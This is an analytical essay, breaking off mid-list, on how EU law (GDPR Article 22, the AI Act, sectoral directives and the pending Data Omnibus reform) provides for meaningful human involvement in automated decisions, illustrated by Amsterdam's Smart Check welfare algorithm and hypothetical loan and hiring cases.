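# Does EU digital law secure meaningful human participation in automated decisions?

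## Automated decisions and what it means to take part in them

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or partly by software. Examples include a lender's program refusing a loan without human review and an official refusing a benefit after reading a risk score. Public authorities in the European Union use such software to calculate benefits, select claims for checking, and assess risks in policing and at borders. Employers, banks and online platforms use it to make decisions about job applicants, borrowers, workers and users. EU law has provided for some human involvement in such decisions for three decades, and newer laws have extended this to artificial intelligence, online platforms and platform work. How much this involvement is worth depends on who takes part and what they can change.

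### A welfare claim in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began to design Smart Check, an algorithm to flag social assistance applications that needed further investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained the model and described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. A high score could lead to an investigation, during which investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or turn up at their homes, and payment may be delayed. According to a city adviser's figures, more than half of the investigations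 of applications found no wrongdoing.

The city tried the system on live applications from April 2023. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the software labelled every application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee checked whether a labelled application really needed investigation, a colleague investigated it and gave an opinion, and a third official, in the income department, granted or refused the benefit. The city concluded that there was "no automated decision-making". It also trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong.

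Three parties might take part in a decision like this. The officials are the overseers, whose task is to check the software or make the decision after it has run. The applicant is the affected person, who, according to the register entry, supplies data and may be investigated but has no say over the label. The third party is a group, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. Late in 2021, city staff showed the council the algorithm's purpose, data and bias analysis. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of age as a sign of risk, and it thought the data processing was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

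The city dropped age and some other variables and continued the project. A test in May 2022 found the initial model nearly twice as likely to flag an applicant wrongly if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and staff reweighted the training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. Human caseworkers were biased in the other direction and more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. Accounts of the pilot differ. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters write that the city found the model neither fair nor effective. In November 2023 the responsible alderman ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, and the city council agreed the following April.

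In the broad sense, human participation means any real part that overseers, affected persons or groups play in a decision or in the design and control of the system behind it.

### The basic terms

Amsterdam's statement that it made no automated decisions relies on a narrow legal sense of the phrase. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts *solely* automated decisions, in which no human has real influence on the outcome. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) uses a wider definition, which covers any system that "augments or replaces human decision-making" by computing classifications or scores. Smart Check clearly meets this definition. The wider definition is also more useful for studying participation, because anyone applying the narrow one must already assume an answer to the question at issue, which is whether the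 official had any real influence.

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, computes more than 13 million scores a month to select people for checks, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a text by lawyers campaigning against the score. According to minutes published by CNAF (2025), members of its own ethics committee heard of a real risk that such a process would legally count as an automated decision, even though a person intervenes, if the score turns out to be decisive.

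Under the GDPR, profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, for instance to predict their work performance, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Profiling does not always lead to a decision, and some automated decisions do not involve it. For example, a system can issue speeding fines based on camera evidence without profiling drivers. Smart Check's scores were profiling, regardless of how the decision that followed is classified.

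*Human intervention* means that a person with power to change the result considers an individual case, before or after the decision. *Human oversight*, a term from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, means that people monitor a high-risk system in use and can disregard, override or stop it. A high-risk system is an AI system used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring, credit, welfare or policing, or one built into certain regulated products. Unlike intervention, oversight can cover a whole system without anyone considering most individual cases.

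### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations often describe their safeguard as "a human in the loop", but engineers and lawyers use the phrase for very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing these arrangements by the human's causal role. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision unless they act. A human is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them. The practical difference may be very small. If software carries out its suggestion only once an official approves, the official is in the loop. If it is reprogrammed to go ahead unless the official objects within ten minutes, the same official is on the loop.

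If a decision cannot take effect until an official signs it, that official is in the loop, even if they sign without thinking. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee human judgement. A human on the loop, who watches the system closely but rarely intervenes, may protect people better.

The human role also depends on which process is considered. An income official was in the loop when Amsterdam granted or refused a benefit. Human involvement in choosing whom to investigate was more mixed. An application labelled suspicious was investigated only if an enforcement employee agreed. An application without the label was not investigated unless someone in the income department chose to send it over, so a person could intervene but did not have to. The design therefore protected better against wrongful suspicion than against missed errors, provided that the enforcement employee did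 more than routinely agree with the label.

People on the loop can watch a system live and step in, review its logs every week, or set limits before it runs and revise them later. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective, but a person can alter a decision only by stepping in before it takes effect, so a weekly review helps only later claimants.

The two scholars read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring someone in the loop, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. They argue that Article 14 may give stronger protection, since a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions could satisfy the bare wording of Article 22. This is a fair point about the wording but a less convincing description of the law in force, because data protection authorities have for years refused to accept rubber-stamping. The loop terms are older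 than the paper and have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, but the causal way of sorting them is the scholars' own proposal and has no legal force.

### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

Biber traces the right behind Article 22 to Article 2 of the French law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. That article barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person, and barred public authorities and private bodies from relying solely on such a profile for an assessment. French law still retains part of the stricter rule for courts.

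The 1995 Data Protection Directive brought the idea into European law. It gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and a right to learn the logic involved. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and in application since May 2018, replaced the directive. It allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only under listed exceptions. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

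The AI Act, by contrast, borrows much of its structure from product safety law. It puts its duties on providers, the organisations that develop a system, or have one developed, and market it under their name, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. One of those duties is human oversight, which benefits the claimant if it works, but the claimant is not a party to it.

Other EU laws have since brought in promises of their own.

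| EU instrument | What it promises |
|---|---|
| GDPR (2016) | Limits on solely automated decisions; human intervention and a chance to contest them |
| Law Enforcement Directive (2016) | A similar limit for police and criminal justice, with human intervention as the minimum safeguard |
| Representative Actions Directive (2020) | Organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers, including over data protection |
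| Digital Services Act (2022) | Platform users can challenge moderation decisions, and software alone may not settle their complaints |
| AI Act (2024) | Human oversight of high-risk systems, and an explanation of some decisions for affected persons |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | Human review of important decisions for platform workers; information and consultation for their representatives |

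In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of amendments. The first, the AI Omnibus, changed the AI Act in July 2026. The second, the Data Omnibus, would change the GDPR and is still under negotiation. The Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights underlies these instruments, and six of its rights matter most for automated decisions. Human dignity (Article 1), the least tangible of the six, is the basis of the old French worry that a machine should not judge a person's character. Respect for private life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8) were at issue when Amsterdam's Participation Council called the data processing disproportionate. The Council's complaint about age as a risk factor concerned discrimination (Article 21). Workers' right to information and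 consultation within the undertaking (Article 27) becomes important when software allocates shifts or rates performance. The other rights in a sense depend on the right to an effective remedy (Article 47), since people who do not know that software scored them can hardly dispute the score.

### When participation is meaningful

EU law does not fully define meaningful human intervention, as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concedes in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025). The oldest guidance is a set of guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and must come from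 someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Dutch paper builds on that and adds working conditions, above all time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' own use of personal data, adds results in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). Together, the three sources yield a five-part test. Participation is meaningful if the person taking part has competence, authority to change the outcome, adequate information, enough time, and a measurable effect on results.

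A reviewer can have formal authority to change an automated decision but be unable to use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has named the wrong person, but has never been told how to change anything in it. Fear can also keep reviewers from overriding a system, because agreeing is safer when an organisation punishes mistaken overrides but never mistaken agreement.

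A competent reviewer knows the field and understands in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. The Dutch authority's questions for organisations include whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm, which is a good check. If no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the authority suggests a team. The EDPS also wants trainees to study cases in which the system failed, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias.

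The Dutch paper gives three examples of why reviewers need more than the data the software used. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look suspicious, an address field may be empty because the authorities keep that person's address secret, and a warehouse worker who clocked in late may have been at the dentist. Reviewers who see only that data will miss these explanations. The paper concludes that if reviewers have no room to consider anything else, the decision may remain solely automated in law, even if one of them signs it.

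The Dutch authority does not specify how much time a reviewer needs, since this varies with the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign. According to the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

The last part of the test, a measurable effect, is the hardest to apply. The obvious measure is how often reviewers overrule the software. The Dutch authority recommends tracking this, but only as a starting point, and it is right to be cautious because the rate doesn't show whether the reversals were correct. Suppose software labels 1,000 claims, gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 50 labels. The override rate is 5% however many of those reversals are correct. If 40 correct a wrong label, 20 errors remain, ten missed and ten new. If only five do, there are 90 errors, more than the software made alone. Better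 evidence comes from planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or from having reviewers decide cases before they see the algorithm's answer; the Dutch paper proposes both. Organisations without such records may find themselves in the position of the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), whose policy response reports the data protection authority's concern that meaningful intervention did not always follow automated selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

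The three sources have somewhat different aims. The 2018 guidelines and the Dutch paper are mainly about a legal threshold. Enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, as the authority confirmed when it released its final guidance with *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) in July 2025. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, and calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A careful, well-trained reviewer with plenty of time could therefore meet the legal threshold and still make decisions worse, as in the example of the 90 errors. The EDPS is also more suspicious of systems that give advice. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions by itself and to supervise it accordingly.

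The EDPS and the Dutch paper also differ on intentions. Following the computer scientist Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS makes "fitting intentions" a condition of effective oversight, meaning that the overseer has to want fair decisions. The Dutch paper looks at the organisation instead, using the example of an insurance intermediary who tells staff not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Outsiders can seldom observe intentions, so there is a case for leaving them out of the test and looking for signs of them in the results. But a reviewer may then meet every visible condition while serving the employer's interest against the claimant's.

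None of this guidance binds organisations as a statute does. Respondents to the Dutch consultation asked about its legal status, PPC Land (2025) reports, and several warned against holding individual reviewers responsible for errors caused by an organisation's choices. The final version still includes reviewers' authority to override decisions and the rate at which they do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). It does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when a decision "significantly affects" someone, and the scope of Article 22 depends on both.

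All three documents focus mainly on the overseer, so the test has to be adapted somewhat for the other parties. For affected persons, authority can only mean a right to make someone with power reconsider the decision, and information has to include the fact that a score exists. The EDPS recommends appeal mechanisms, feedback forms and anonymous reporting. It also wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" in design, though this need not include a vote. Information can also come late. CNAF released the source code of its current scoring algorithm only on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusals, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that took the fund to court.

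Amsterdam's Participation Council did fairly well on most parts of the test. It received a detailed briefing and had months to deliberate, its members knew the welfare system firsthand, and its objections changed the model. But it lacked authority, so the city could take its advice on variables and disregard its advice to stop, and it did both. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

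## What data protection law requires

Amsterdam could set aside its Participation Council's advice because data protection law gives groups very little say. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to assess a planned use of personal data beforehand if it is likely to be risky. "Where appropriate", the controller must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but it need not follow them. The regulation's main provision for participation, Article 22, applies to individuals.

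### Article 22 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Despite this wording, the EU's data protection authorities read the paragraph as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines. Under that reading, controllers must comply even if nobody invokes the right, so the paragraph also protects people who do not know about it.

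The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, states that a decision "may include a measure", which suggests a broad meaning. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This breadth matters when software acts early in a process. Amsterdam looked at the last step and found that a human official granted or refused the benefit. But if labelling an application for investigation is itself a decision, the human whose role matters is the enforcement employee who confirmed the label.

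Most disputes over Article 22 concern the word "solely". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision under the article as one taken "without meaningful human involvement". That is a good summary of how the authorities read the article, but the word "meaningful" does not appear in it. Because the authorities do not count token involvement, whether a decision was "solely" automated depends on how much influence a particular employee had, which is a difficult question of fact.

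A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. Recital 71's two examples of "similarly significant" effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The factors in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates. Most targeted advertising does not meet this standard. Paragraph 1 also covers favourable decisions, so in principle it applies to an automatic loan approval.

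Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three cases. The first is when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. The guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a controller cannot rely on this exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to make a first selection.

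The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided the law lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR, for example, allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a public task, such as speeding fines, but not if they rest on profiling. Smart Check's scores were profiling, so Amsterdam could not have relied on this exception. If the label was a decision with significant effects, its legality depended on whether the enforcement employee really checked it. French law is more permissive. It lets authorities make administrative decisions by algorithm if they can explain in detail how they applied the algorithm to the person, but it does not let software alone decide an administrative appeal.

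The third exception is the person's explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is hard to show if a job applicant or benefit claimant has no other way to apply. In practice, a controller that wants valid consent should offer a route on which a human decides, but having that route rather weakens the case for needing consent to automation. Under all three exceptions, paragraph 4 bars controllers from basing these decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless they have explicit consent or rely on a law serving a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases.

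Under Article 22(3), a controller relying on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The provision does not extend these participation rights to decisions authorised by law, for which the authorising legislature chooses the safeguards. This is a large omission, because public authorities mostly rely on such authorisation. A claimant whose benefit an algorithm lawfully cancels may have a right of appeal under national administrative law, but has no express right to human intervention under Article 22.

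Paragraph 3 also sets few requirements for the human intervention. The intervention is "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer may be a colleague of the people who set up the system. The paragraph does not specify the competence, information or time the reviewer must have, which are three of the five parts of the test for meaningful participation. It does imply that the reviewer has authority to change the outcome, since contesting a decision before someone who cannot change it would be pointless. Under Article 12, the controller must normally report within a month on what it has done about a request, but it does not have to change its decision.

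### What people have a right to know

People can use these safeguards only if they know that software made the decision. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere. Both require the controller to disclose, without being asked, that it makes decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of these decisions for the person. Under Article 15, the person can request the same information and a copy of their data, either before or after the decision.

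Only recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of the particular decision, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Scholars disagreed for years about whether people had a right to such an explanation. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

Two gaps remain. First, Articles 13 to 15 do not require a controller to tell someone, at the moment of refusal, that software has just refused them. A sentence in a privacy notice they accepted months earlier can be enough. Second, the duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22, so a controller that believes its decisions fall outside that article can stay silent about how they work. The affected person needs to know what the human did to show that Article 22 applies,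 but is entitled to the most useful information only if it does apply.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment for extensive automated evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decisions to be based "solely" on automated processing, so the legislature was evidently able to regulate partly automated decisions when it wanted to. But the assessment is written for the controller and sometimes the supervisory authority, and the applicant has no general right to see it.

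### One refused loan in three versions

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender's software gives her a score of 412, below its cut-off of 450, because a credit register still lists a debt she paid off two years ago.

In the first version, the lender refuses the loan by automatic message, with no human involved. This is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so the lender needs an exception and will probably claim that the decision was necessary for a contract. If it was, the lender must already have told her about the automated decisions and their logic. She can explain that she has paid the debt, contest the refusal, and ask for a person to look at her case. If the decision was not necessary for a contract and she did not give explicit consent, the refusal was unlawful.

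In the second version, an employee sees the score and the word "refuse" on a screen and confirms it, as he confirms every refusal. The lender records this as a human decision, so its privacy notice does not mention automated decisions and its refusal letter does not offer a review. On the authorities' reading, the records are wrong and the woman has the same rights as in the first version, but she has no obvious way of finding this out. She can get a copy of her data under Article 15 and have the old debt corrected under Article 16, but the correction does not oblige the lender to reconsider the loan.

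The third employee opens the file, notices that the debt is old, calls the applicant, and has the power to approve the loan. He still refuses it because she has just started a new job and is on probation. Article 22 does not apply because a human made the decision. The applicant has received something close to human intervention, and having it before the decision is usually better than having it after. But this employee can also be wrong, for example by misreading her contract. She has no right under Article 22 to contest his refusal, and no certain right under Article 15 to learn how the score that sent her file to him was calculated.

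The rights in paragraph 3 therefore disappear in both the second and third versions, by law in the third but only in practice in the second. The structural problem with Article 22 is that the restriction on automation and the person's safeguards both depend on the word "solely", so a human step removes both. Yet a person facing a half-automated decision may need an explanation and a second look just as much as someone facing a fully automated one.

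The lender also has an incentive to sign refusals without properly reviewing them, which protects no applicants but takes the least time. If the lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, and one refused applicant in 50 would object if told how, hearing those 200 people properly at half an hour each would take 100 hours. Reconsidering all 10,000 files with the same care would take 5,000 hours, while signing them all at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. These figures are invented, but the order of the three options is realistic.

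Article 5 of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles. A data protection authority can order the controller to hand over information about what its employees actually do, and an organisation can complain on the applicant's behalf under Article 80. But these safeguards operate after the decision has been made, and usually only if someone suspects that an employee signed it off without really considering it.

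### Police, borders and consumer credit

Other EU laws attach the human to a different point in the process, and some avoid the word "solely".

| Law | When a human must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, after a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | 25 May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | On request, if a law authorises a solely automated decision | National laws due by 6 May 2018 |
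| Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive | After every automated match, before police or other authorities act on it | National laws due by 25 May 2018 |
| ETIAS Regulation | After every automated hit, before a refusal | When the system starts; planned for late 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | On request, if a credit assessment involves automated processing | 20 November 2026 |

The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and criminal justice authorities, to which the GDPR mostly does not apply. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them with safeguards, "at least the right to obtain human intervention". Consent or a contract cannot justify such a decision. The directive is stricter than the GDPR here, since a law that authorises an automated police decision must always provide for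 human intervention. Its related protections are weaker than the GDPR's. The chance to state one's view or challenge the decision appears only in a recital, and the right of access does not include the logic of the system. A suspect may therefore be entitled to human review but have little information with which to contest the decision.

Under the PNR Directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares it with police databases and with criteria set in advance, such as travel patterns linked to trafficking. Staff must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means" before passing it on. The authority that receives the match may not base a decision that seriously harms the passenger solely on the automated processing. Both safeguards apply without the passenger asking for them, and the passenger may never learn of them. This is useful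 because people cannot contest a suspicion they do not know about, but only the people overseeing the process take part in it.

ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, is for visitors who do not need a visa. Software will compare each application with EU databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a hit, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether the data match the applicant. If they do, or if doubts remain, a national unit assesses the case. The regulation forbids that unit from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. Only a person can therefore refuse an application, and an applicant who is refused learns the grounds and can appeal. The regulation dates from 2018, but in 2025 the EU postponed the start of operations to the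 last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period to follow. No legal text can settle whether the national units will do more than confirm hits.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 comes closest to fixing Article 22. Its right to human intervention applies if a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns someone down must tell them that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

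For the woman with the old debt, this changes two of the three versions. She now has a right to a review whether the employee signs everything or thinks about the decision. She does not have to prove anything about the employee, because the software's part in the assessment is enough. She also learns of her right when she needs it.

The lender still reviews its own decision, and the directive has no test of whether the reviewer is competent or has enough time. The directive does not cover mortgages, business borrowing by the self-employed or, as a rule, loans above €100,000. Because it is a directive, the applicant has to rely on the national law that implements it. But its drafting shows that EU legislators can treat whether a decision may be automated separately from whether the person gets a hearing.

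### The Data Omnibus

The current reform of the GDPR does not take up this idea. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would instead make solely automated decisions easier to justify. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, shows the Council's changes marked against the Commission's wording.

The Commission's version drops the phrase about a right not to be subject to such decisions. It says a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only under one of the same three exceptions. It also adds to the contract exception that a decision can be necessary even if someone could make it by other means. The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason and presented the package as preserving the existing level of protection.

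AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. On the wording alone, this is slightly overstated, because "may only where" still forbids such decisions outside the exceptions. But the redraft no longer starts from the individual's right. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, so starting from a permission instead gives a lender a better argument for a generous reading.

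The addition to the contract exception would have more effect. If the lender employs 20 trained loan officers, that is currently evidence that it does not need to refuse people automatically, but under the Commission's text it would be irrelevant. There is a reasonable argument for this change. Humans can make almost any decision if a company hires enough of them, so the exception would almost never apply if it excluded every decision a human could make. But the Commission's text would leave the word "necessary" with almost no meaning, because the lender would have to show only that it needs to assess borrowers before lending to them, which is true of every lender.

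The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. Ten days later the member states received a first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of the change to the "architecture" of Article 22. In a separate article, *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. It took the removal of the change as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities.

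The Council of the EU's May draft only partly justifies EDRi's relief. It restores the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, and it keeps the limits on sensitive data and the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. But recital 38 also keeps the Commission's position on necessity, which is that a human's ability to take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. The controller therefore has to compare automated methods only with each other, and not with a decision by the 20 loan officers.

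Under the present Article 22, the *decision* must be necessary for the contract, whereas under the Council's May redraft the *processing* must be. Read literally, the redraft is stricter, because a lender would have to show why it needed to use software and not merely why it needed to decide. Recital 38 supports the opposite reading. A court would have to reconcile the two, so a reform meant to provide legal certainty would have created a new dispute about the word "necessary".

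Business groups wanted to keep more of the Commission's original proposal. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Denmark made a similar complaint in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), saying that no single change was a red line but that together they left "not much simplification". These objections concern the watering down of the whole package and do not show that companies found Article 22 in particular unworkable.

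The Council presidency hoped for agreement in June. The cover note to its draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records five compromise texts since January and amendments to 14 articles of the GDPR. It lists last-minute changes on pseudonymised data, biometrics, contact details and tax cooperation, but none on Article 22. Germany and seven other states then asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech technology association. AAVIT and the European industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the delay.

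The member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating mandate (ST 14756/26) on 21 October, after a failed attempt two weeks earlier. Agence Europe reported one late amendment to the GDPR part, a Commission report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but the German objections it describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Because the disputes reported after May were about subjects other than Article 22, the May draft is a reasonable guide to the member states' approach to that article, though the mandate's exact wording may differ.

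### Access requests under the Data Omnibus

The package would also change the right of access, on which Article 22 depends. Controllers can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wanted to let them also refuse people who use the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This would have seriously restricted anyone contesting an automated decision. For example, a platform could have refused a driver who asked for her data to get her account back, at least on a narrow view of what counts as data protection.

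The Council of the EU's May draft is more careful. A controller can refuse a request on this ground only if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention", and repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The examples of abuse include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, and making a request with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a lawsuit could see that last intention in an ordinary search for evidence. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the October mandate would also make unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse, though the Council's press release leaves open how far this goes.

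The May draft would make a smaller change to Article 13. Controllers with a simple and direct relationship to their customers, such as craftsmen, would not have to give customers information that the customers can be expected to have already. The exemption would not apply to controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22. This safeguard is useful, but it has the familiar weakness of depending on controllers to recognise that their decisions are solely automated. The draft reduces this risk by also excluding high-risk processing from the exemption, and its recitals rule out the exemption for employment and relations with public authorities.

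Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft changes the word "solely" in Article 22. A credit applicant whose refusal an employee signs without reading would therefore be in the same position as now, and would have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. An applicant for a job or a flat would have no equivalent protection.

Parliament still has to adopt its own position before it can begin negotiations with the Council. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions and data rights from an earlier draft. It is still some way from a vote, however, and Rijo reports more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy organisation noyb rated 248 of these, all from the centre-right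 European People's Party, as weakening privacy. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the camps were still far apart in early October.

The European Parliament has to decide whether a company may call automation necessary when its own staff could do the work, and how much proof the company needs before it refuses a request for access. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, which would be after the end-of-2026 deadline EU leaders set for the omnibus packages. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law.

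## What the AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people mainly through rights they can invoke after a decision. The AI Act relies mostly on duties that start before the decision. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose those people and equip them for the task. Neither duty depends on a request, so in principle both protect someone who never learns that software assessed them.

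Suppose a hotel chain receives 400 applications for ten receptionist posts. A screening tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and recruiters see only the 70 who score above 75. One woman scores 68 because the tool marks her down for the two years she spent caring for her father, and she receives a standard rejection. The hotel chain is the deployer, and the software company that sold it the tool is the provider.

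### Which systems need an overseer

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as rejecting everyone without a work permit, normally falls outside the definition. Its decisions can still count as solely automated under the GDPR.

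Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes biometric identification, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated matching and ranking tools as an example.

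Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company might therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by banning recruitment in its terms of service while selling a general AI assistant to recruiters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop most such attempts. A system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer would not help if the marketing promotes those uses. An employer who turns a general assistant into a screening tool can take on the provider's obligations.

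The draft guidelines also address the human step that causes difficulty under Article 22. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports the general principle that human involvement does not affect classification. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises the draft more narrowly, as saying that adding a person does not help a provider if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. This might allow providers whose users can overturn the output to avoid high-risk classification. The law firm's version fits Article 6 better, because a reviewer does not change what a system is for. The hotel chain therefore gains nothing under the AI Act by having an employee sign the refusals, though it might under the GDPR.

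Article 6(3) does let some listed systems escape the high-risk duties. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a recruiter's assessment.
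- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

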